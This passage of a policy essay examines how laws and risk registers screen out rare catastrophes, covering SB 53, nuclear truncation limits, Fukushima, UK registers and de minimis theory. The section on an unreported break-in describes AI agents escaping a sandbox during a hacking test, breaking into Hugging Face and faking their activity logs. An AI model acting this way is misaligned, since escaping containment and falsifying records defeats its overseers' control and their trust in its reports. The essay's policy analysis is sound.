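A 1-in-100,000 chance that a model escapes its developer's control and kills everyone amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. This risk easily passes the tests of severity and behaviour, but it is harder to say whether it is "material", because the law doesn't define the word. A court that weighed probability against magnitude, as in *Basic v. Levinson*, would surely find the risk material, but one that thought more like an accountant might call it remote. A 10% chance of an attack that kills 60 people carries only six expected deaths, yet either court would probably find it material.

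Other routes to extinction fall outside the legal test however "material" is defined. If an AI system gave bad advice in a crisis and a president lawfully ordered a nuclear strike, a human would have made the decision and the federal government would have carried it out. People might also hand over control of the economy and the army to AI systems step by step, without any system evading human control.

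The clearest gap is harm spread over many incidents. If a model materially contributed to 1,000 separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die and no single incident would reach the legal threshold. Risk registers have the same splitting problem, but here the legislature wrote the splitting into the law. A lot would also depend on what counts as one incident, which the law doesn't define either. If one flaw let thousands of users misuse a model on the same day, a prosecutor might count one incident and the developer thousands.

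It is possible to estimate how much such a line leaves out. Suppose that the death tolls of all fatal AI incidents follow a Pareto curve starting at one death. For an exponent $a$ above 1, the share of expected deaths that comes from incidents killing more than 50 people is

$$50^{-(a-1)}$$

With $a = 2$, the law would cover only 2% of the expected deaths. With $a = 1.2$ it would cover 46%, and with $a = 1$ and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, about 83%. A minimum severity excludes common, small harms, so it leaves out the smallest share of expected deaths when the tail is heavy, whereas a likelihood cutoff leaves out the most in that case. For someone who worries mainly about rare catastrophes, the 50-person line is among the least troubling parts of SB 53.

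The law's scope has also changed. An earlier draft would have covered only harm to more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments excluded losses of equity, so a collapse in share prices wouldn't count towards the $1 billion.

The last case is a risk that nobody has modelled, which may not count as "foreseeable". In American negligence cases, courts often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. If the word is read that way, "evading the control of its frontier developer" could cover many mechanisms that no one has thought of, much as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios does. The first disaster of a new kind will make later ones foreseeable, but a developer has to apply the law before anything has gone wrong.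 It does so using capability thresholds that it defines itself, and it can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't imagined.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from their isolated environment during an OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it.

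SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report within 15 days. Three require actual harm: a breach involving a model's weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a catastrophe of the kind defined above. The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

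KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording seems to leave room for argument, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which the test was presumably not designed to produce. The state evidently read the exclusion as applying anyway.

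Near misses are some of the best evidence about rare catastrophes. If one escape in a hundred injures somebody, and developers report only the escapes that do, officials who rely on those reports will not learn of any escape until, on average, a hundred have happened.

The gap also works against SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. According to the study, SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them, and the government checks. The study recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and ensure that the government gets enough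 information about serious incidents.

There is now some agreement on that last point. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked California to add rules to the law. In the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal bill, three of the four triggers for an incident report require no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

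### Who decides what is acceptable?

The EU AI Act does less of the filtering in its definition of systemic risk. The definition also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the 1,000 smaller attacks could count. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

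METR (2025) has published an example of a company framework based mainly on the Code, with separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. The Code requires companies to always assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to look for others. For each risk, they write scenarios, estimate probability and severity in numbers or words, and do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Companies are more likely to notice an unmodelled risk this way than by working from a list of three behaviours.

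A path to extinction through loss of control would therefore get at least some analysis, however unlikely it seemed. The company may then go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it sets and justifies the criteria itself, mostly in terms of what the model can do. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so one company could accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster that another would refuse.

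In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions for acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee of action if a company disagrees with the institute about whether a model is safe.

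The committee is right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a risk that falls mostly on other people. But a public definition of acceptable risk could also hide catastrophes. If ministers declared anything below 1 in 100,000 a year acceptable, however many people might die, they would write the national risk assessment's old cutoff into law. To avoid this, the definition would have to require lower probabilities for larger disasters.

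Other American states have mostly moved towards California's SB 53. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, although it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed in mid-2026, and KPMG (2026) suggests that such laws could become a "de facto" national standard.

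A common standard would save companies money, but it would also spread any mistake in the definition. If three states each write their own rules, one may cover a danger that another misses, but if they all copy the single-incident rule, none will cover the 1,000 smaller attacks. There is no common standard yet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

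### Why legislators draw lines anyway

Companies need to know in advance what the law requires of them, and vague terms make that difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. A company may not know, for example, whether a 1% chance of ten deaths counts as severe. SB 53 sets a threshold for the number of deaths, but not for their probability.

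Courts also need facts they can check. After an incident, a judge can count the dead and add up the damage, but nobody can verify that the chance beforehand was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Even after a disaster, it would be hard to prove that a developer was wrong to call the risk "very low", because very unlikely events sometimes happen. This is a good reason to attach penalties to countable facts. SB 53's penalties are small in any case. According to the later Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, a thousandth of the damage that makes an incident catastrophic.

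The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 targets the largest developers and the most dangerous models to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But revenue and computing power are imperfect guides to danger, and the legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he objected in part that a focus on the largest models, which SB 53 largely shares, could give people "a false sense of security".

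An agency that received thousands of trivial reports might also overlook a serious one. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' general approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

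These arguments are strongest for duties that carry heavy costs or penalties. They are weaker when the duty is only to name a risk or send a confidential report, since a mistaken entry does little harm. A legislature could keep the 50-person threshold for fines and still require developers to list the dangers they considered and judged immaterial. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a danger that a developer judges immaterial can be left out of the summary.

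California may change some of this. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on wider incident reporting and compulsory independent checks by November 16. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

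## What happened when other fields screened out rare disasters?

Nuclear engineers also leave rare accidents out of their calculations, but their professional standard requires them to check how much risk they have left out. They estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged by adding up the frequencies of the combinations of failures that would cause the damage, such as the grid connection being lost and then two backup generators failing to start. A power station has so many parts that a computer can't list every combination, so analysts discard any whose frequency falls below a truncation limit.

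### Lowering the limit until the total settles

The American rules are in ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Analysts choose a limit, calculate the total, then lower the limit tenfold and calculate again. An earlier edition, from 2009, suggested stopping once each tenfold reduction changes the total by less than the one before and the last changes it by less than 5%. The table gives an invented example. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

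| Truncation limit, per reactor-year | Core damage, per million reactor-years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 16.0 | |
| 1 in 10 billion | 18.8 | +17.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 19.8 | +5.3% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 20.1 | +1.5% |

The analyst can stop at the fourth row. The three increases are 2.8, 1.0 and 0.3, so each is roughly a third of the one before. If later increases kept shrinking by a factor of 0.3, everything still missing would add up to

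$$0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots) = 0.3 \times \frac{0.3}{1-0.3} \approx 0.13$$

per million reactor-years, or about 0.6% of the total.

A rule that judged each combination separately couldn't give this assurance. A combination with a frequency of 5 in a trillion looks negligible, but a million of them would add 5 per million to the total, about a quarter of it. An analyst using a fixed limit of 1 in 100 billion would discard all of them without noticing. If the analyst then lowered the limit to 1 in a trillion, the total would jump, and the analyst would keep lowering it.

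The limits are also far below the risk that regulators accept. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. In the invented example, the analyst discards a combination only if it is at least 100 million times rarer than the core damage figure, whereas a company that drops every AI risk below 1% has no such margin.

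Core damage can be contained or catastrophic, so the standard has analysts run the same check on large early releases of radiation. It makes exceptions for severity too. Under the 2009 edition, analysts could generally drop a triggering event rarer than 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, but not if it would burst the reactor vessel or let radiation bypass the containment building. (An AI register would need to run the check on expected harm, because its outcomes differ so much in size.)

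Even when the total settles, it includes only the accidents in the model. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned more than 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems at once. Lowering the truncation limit would never have revealed this problem in a model that left out fires and treated those systems as failing independently. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, now requires operators with one type of licence to upgrade their analyses every four years to include the triggering events in the standards it has endorsed. This adds new kinds of accident to the models once engineers have recognised them.

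The world's accident record is a weak test of these calculations. By 2011, commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had exactly met the American limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 1.4 accidents with core damage. There had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the chance of three or more at that rate is about 17%. Soviet and Japanese reactors also didn't have to meet the American limit.

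### The 15.7-metre estimate

Engineers had modelled something close to the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. Three years before the accident, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a calculation that showed a tsunami rising well above the ground under the main buildings, which was 10 metres above sea level.

| Year | Basis | Tsunami height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original permit, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
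| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The society's method again, with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami at the site | About 14–15 m |

The 2008 figure was based on a different assumption about where earthquakes could happen. In 2002 a government panel of seismologists had concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, which had no record of one. The panel put the chance over 30 years at 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. TEPCO's engineers moved a model of an 1896 earthquake from further north to the sea off Fukushima and calculated the resulting wave.

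TEPCO's managers regarded the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate as hypothetical. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question, and the company kept its existing design height while it waited. It gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The water knocked out cooling pumps, electrical panels and most of the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

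So TEPCO screened out the tsunami because the science was unsettled, without deciding that the tsunami was too unlikely to matter. Japan's parliamentary inquiry rejected this reasoning in 2012 and called the accident man-made. It concluded that sound managers act on a risk they can't rule out "even if details have yet to be scientifically confirmed", and that TEPCO had instead used further studies and lobbying to delay. A separate government inquiry recommended that planners prepare for disasters of this size whatever their probability. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised TEPCO for taking no interim precautions after the higher estimates, and the regulator for not insisting on any.

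The inquiries took place after the outcome was known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiments, showed that people who learn the outcome of an event overestimate how predictable it was. We also hear about the 15.7-metre estimate only because a tsunami followed. Other companies must have had alarming estimates on file that we never heard about because no disaster followed.

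Japan's courts have been more forgiving than the inquiries. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, after lower courts had doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to make such a tsunami foreseeable. In 2022 it had ruled that the state didn't have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real wave, which came from a larger earthquake and a different direction. Neither ruling shows that it was wise to do nothing, because the criminal case required proof of personal guilt and the 2022 reasoning concerned one seawall.

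Using only the numbers available in 2008 helps limit hindsight. A 6% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Even if TEPCO had given the seismologists only a 10% chance of being right, the risk would have been about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the American limit for core damage from all causes. The risk would fall below that limit if fewer than half of such earthquakes would have flooded the plant, which was possible because the 15.7-metre estimate was the highest of several trial calculations. It isn't obvious from these numbers that TEPCO had to build an enormous wall at once, but it had good reason to take cheaper steps, such as waterproofing the rooms that held its electrical equipment.

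Another company did something similar at the Tokai plant, further down the coast. After a new tsunami estimate from the prefecture, it raised the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. In 2011 the tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. The work wasn't quite finished and one pump flooded, but the others kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

### "Up to 100 fatalities"

The British government's 2017 risk register included new infectious diseases, and officials rated them 4 out of 5 for likelihood. But *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021) reports that their scenario had several thousand people falling ill and "up to 100 fatalities". By November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19, more than 1,600 times the scenario's maximum.

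The register left out the severe end of the risk because officials chose a "reasonable worst-case scenario", not because of a likelihood cutoff. The Lords' report describes this scenario as a subjective choice somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Readers of the register could see that a new disease was likely, but not that it could be catastrophic.

The same register did include an influenza pandemic with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, so the government had listed a disaster of about the right size. A 2016 influenza exercise found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and a coronavirus exercise that year raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. A participant in the influenza exercise told the Lords that Brexit had left a "lack of will" to act on the lessons. A worse coronavirus scenario might have prompted officials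 to plan for testing and isolation, but the influenza entry shows that they could list a risk and still not address it.

Besides setting a threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year for the full, classified assessment, the methodology released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry let officials exclude a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This makes sense for planning a response, because hospitals need generators whatever causes a blackout. It is less useful for prevention, because the measures that stop a storm from cutting the power won't stop a hacker. The document also shows how easily people mishandle small numbers. It converts 1 in 100,000 to "0.00001%", which is a hundred times too low.

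The House of Lords committee found a bias against unlikely, high-impact risks. One cause was the two-year horizon that the assessment then used for everything. An official defended it by saying that longer forecasts are more uncertain, but the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee also doubted the likelihood scores, because many were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

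John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, objected to how officials averaged impact scores across different kinds of harm. A risk that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 in each of six other categories would average about 1.6, which looks minor.

Some witnesses did not want a longer list. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, thought the 38 risks in the 2020 public register were already too many to help much in setting priorities. Several others wanted the government to plan for the common consequences of disasters and worry less about their causes.

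The UK Government replied that it agreed with the spirit of the report and was already reviewing its method. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a minister says the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part. By 2023 officials had lengthened the horizon to five years, except for deliberate attacks. This partly restored the practice of 2015, when the five-year horizon covered attacks too. Under the current guide, the most severe consequences drive the impact score, which should fix the problem with averages. Since 2025, officials have also been able to update individual risks whenever the evidence changes, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025).

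The likelihood scale has become less informative about rare events. The Lords' report describes bands that increase by a factor of ten. The current bands increase by a factor of about five, and the lowest covers everything below 0.2%, so a 1-in-600 risk shares a band with a 1-in-60,000 one. If the scale still used factors of ten and kept the same top band (above 25%), its lowest band would cover only risks below 0.025%, and those two risks would be in different bands. The UK Government's 2026 guide gives no minimum likelihood for entry, and it isn't clear whether the old threshold still applies.

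Officials still assess only one reasonable worst case for each risk, the same rule that hid the scale of Covid-19. The public inquiry into the pandemic recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single scenarios of this kind. Officials have corrected the scenario only for pandemics, the one risk whose tail they had seen. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen now has the top impact score and a 5–25% likelihood, and the scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

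The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026) found that most resilience plans still dealt with one emergency at a time, even though several might happen together or set each other off.

### Where AI fits on the British register

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a category for long-term problems that do gradual damage. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these risks and has a chapter on the use and capability of AI. Departments that assess sudden emergencies must also show how chronic risks could make those emergencies worse, and the 2026 guide mentions that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

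This arrangement suits harms such as a slow loss of skills, but it is a poor fit for a model that escapes human control, which might do its damage within hours. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that officials kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, without answering yes or no. The next register came out in July. Its guide describes new entries on data centres, water systems, interference in democracy and the criminal courts, among others, but none on losing control of AI.

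By October the government was taking the possibility more seriously. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, which it warned could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually handle. Ministers are also considering how organisations could report near misses and whether to cover loss of control under a cybersecurity bill.

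The register's focus on consequences gives some protection in the meantime. If an AI system shut down the electricity grid, emergency planners could use their existing plans for a national power cut. But this works only for disasters with consequences similar to those of an entry already on the register, and no entry has consequences comparable to human extinction.

### One in a billion and one in a hundred

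Aircraft designers work with much smaller probabilities than anyone puts in an AI survey. Their limit for each type of catastrophic system failure, one in a billion per flight-hour, began as a share of a total. Regulators observed that large aircraft had a serious accident about once per million flight-hours, and that about a tenth of these accidents came from faulty systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total among them:

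$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The number 100 was a guess, but the reasoning is similar to the nuclear engineers' in that the limit for each failure depends on how many possible failures there are. Designers also have to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

For dams, the acceptable chance of failure falls as the possible death toll rises. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's federal dams, looks for ways to reduce the risk when a dam's expected deaths exceed about 0.001 a year. A dam whose failure would kill ten people should therefore have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and one whose failure would kill 1,000 should have less than a 1 in a million chance. The Army Corps of Engineers, which also runs dams, keeps the cases that a likelihood cutoff would have removed. If a failure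 would kill more than 1,000 people but has a chance below 1 in a million a year, officials review the dam individually.

The table converts these limits, and the smallest nonzero answer on a survey that takes whole percentages, into yearly figures.

| Limit or answer | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| US reactor, large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million |
| US dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people | 1 in 1 million |
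| Aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, one type of catastrophic failure | 1 in 330,000 |
| US reactor, core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI survey, 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,400 |
| AI survey, 1% within five years | 1 in 500 |

Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 0.0005% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years, which is the highest chance a large reactor is allowed to have of releasing its radiation over the same period. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, the expert has to enter either 0 or 1%, which is 2,000 times too high. Such a survey can't distinguish a technology that would satisfy a nuclear regulator from one whose risk is a thousand times the limit.

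Aviation's use of one-in-a-billion probabilities doesn't mean AI surveys should ask for answers that precise. Aviation engineers get those figures by testing parts that fail much more often and combining the results. If two independent units each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works because engineers have records for the parts, the design stays much the same for years, and they understand how one failure leads to another. AI developers have none of these advantages. Two safety filters trained on similar data may miss the same dangerous request, so multiplying their error rates could make the system look far safer than it is. Companies also replace their models every few months. And unlike floods or metal fatigue, misuse involves people who deliberately look for weak points.

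Even in aviation, the numbers depend on someone classifying the failure correctly. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a false activation of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, so they didn't class it as catastrophic. This let the company use a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS, as happened in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

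The dam guidelines also stop making sense when extended to the largest AI risks. If eight billion lives are at stake, keeping expected deaths below 0.001 a year requires an annual probability below 1 in 8 trillion, which no engineer could demonstrate for anything. These fields didn't start out with strict limits, either. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. One of them, the Teton Dam in Idaho, collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, so it had no operating record from which to estimate the risk.

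## When is it reasonable to set a small probability aside?

Engineers can't show that a dam has less than a 1 in 8 trillion chance of failing each year, and a committee can't investigate every disaster that unlikely. Some risks have to be left out, and a probability cutoff is a simple way to choose which. If very improbable risks are also unusually expensive to reduce, ignoring them may lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits, with much less work. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) acknowledge this defence but argue that nobody should ignore a risk just because it is unlikely.

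Forecasts of tiny probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. In practice, scoring would not reveal that the second forecaster overstates every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

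The best-known argument for a cutoff is that without one, anybody can manufacture an emergency. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, worth about one happy day to him. In return the mugger promises to use magic tomorrow to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain in happy days is

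$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

Pascal values every extra day equally and always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page, the mugger in the original version, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That version is closer to a risk register. If an organisation ranked risks by expected harm and accepted any probability above zero, whoever made up the largest death toll could get their risk ranked first.

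### Treating small chances as zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Shrinking them wouldn't be enough, because the mugger in Pascal's mugging could raise the offer to compensate.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities back about three centuries to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who was puzzled by a gambling game. In the modern version, you flip a coin until it lands on heads and win $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ flips. You have a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, but Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His solution was to ignore the very long runs of tails. *Longtermism and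 Tiny Probabilities* lists some of the probability thresholds people have suggested, and each gives the game a modest price.

| Who proposed it | Ignore chances below | Expected winnings from the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

The highest of these thresholds is 200 billion times the lowest, and critics object that any choice is arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's question of why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger. Peterson's answer is that the limit is vague. The objection that limits are arbitrary seems fairly weak, since speed limits are arbitrary too and we still need them. But Lundgren and Stefánsson add that no single limit, even a vague one, could suit every situation. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death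 for each person might be negligible in a village of 100, but it would mean 800,000 expected deaths if it applied to everyone alive.

A more serious problem is that the verdict depends on how someone describes the outcomes. In an example from Pruss (2022), a machine picks a whole number at random from −1 to 99,998 and you receive that many dollars. The average prize is almost $50,000. But each number has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, so under Buffon's threshold you would ignore all of them and consider the game worthless. If you described the same game as having two outcomes, a prize of $50,000 or more, or a smaller one, you would ignore neither. A pandemic can disappear from a register for the same reason when an analyst splits it into four routes. Pruss considers a more charitable rule, under which you ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but the rule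 doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore first.

Ignored risks can also add up to a near-certainty. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A council responsible for 1,000 people sees a 0.1% chance of a death and ignores it. If 10,000 councils do this, we should expect about ten deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the rule fails whether people apply it locally or to the whole population over time. Applying it locally means ignoring deaths that are almost sure to happen. To apply it to the whole population, people have to predict the effects of every other chemical and every future decision, so the rule no longer saves them any work.

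The second half of that argument is a little too strong. Nuclear engineers do something like the global version when they lower their truncation limit until the total barely changes, although they have a model of the whole plant. An AI company that looks only at its own latest model is more like one of the councils.

A strict cutoff also makes people indifferent to improvements that have no downside. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst ranking paints for a playground by health risk alone. One paint is safe, and the other slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the analyst has to rank the paints as equal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, an official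 would see no reason to prefer a 1 in 200 million chance of extinction to a 1 in 200,000 chance, though the larger risk means about 40,000 more expected deaths.

Defenders have tried to repair the de minimis principle. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, answer Aven and Seif, who consider the principle useful for handling risk in practice. The philosopher Martin Smith would ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of sufficiently improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject that version too. Smith's version looks especially unsuitable for new technologies, since a catastrophe that has never happened could seem abnormal however likely it was.

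### Every theory has a price

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that the alternatives to cutoffs must also have strange results. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. Each time you accept, the devil offers another swap that multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket promises $10^{50{,}000}$ years and has less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of working.

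Each swap looks like a good deal, but if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it favours any long shot, however unlikely, when the prize is big enough. They call it "timid" if, at some point, no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. A theory that is neither must accept that every swap in a series can be an improvement and still leave you no better off than at the start.

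The same choice arises with harms. A reckless person would accept 1,000 years of suffering for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vastly longer period. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold avoids this but is extremely timid. Beckstead and Thomas examine a careful version called tail discounting, which truncates the tails on principle. It gives almost no weight to the most extreme outcomes at either end and uses them only to break ties. It handles the playground paints correctly and doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the outcomes. But it treats a risk just below the threshold that $10^{80}$ people will suffer for a year as no worse than a very slightly larger risk, just above the threshold, that one person will suffer for an hour.

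Another way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad an outcome can be, much as a severity scale does when its top band starts at 1,000 deaths. Suppose a year of suffering for 10 billion people is already close to the limit, and you have to choose between two bets on a coin flip. In the first, heads means 10 billion people suffer for a year and tails means one person has an enjoyable day. In the second, heads means $10^{80}$ people suffer for a year and tails means that one person has two enjoyable days. The limit makes the extra suffering almost irrelevant, so you would choose the second bet for the extra enjoyable day.

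None of this settles what a government should do about a 1 in 1,000 risk. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails for extremely small or fast ones. Similarly, a decision theory that has absurd implications at a probability of 1 in $10^{21}$ may still be right about the probabilities people usually face.

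Another reason to ignore the mugger doesn't require a threshold. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, Pascal has no more reason to think that magic will reward him for paying than for refusing. This argument doesn't settle every case, since the mugger's promise might count as slight evidence, but it does separate invented harms from those with a plausible mechanism. A model helping someone build a biological weapon is such a mechanism, and nobody thinks that withholding the help is equally likely to cause an attack.

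### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI, whether high or low, are too unreliable for public policy. Extinction by AI has no "reference class", meaning a set of similar past events to estimate from. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by combining physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record in forecasting elections doesn't help much, because the questions are so different.

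They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters good reason to err on the high side. On the same evenly spread questions, a forecaster who replaced every probability below 1% with zero would receive an infinite penalty about once in every 20,000 forecasts, while one who rounded them up to 1% could make a hundred million forecasts without anyone noticing.

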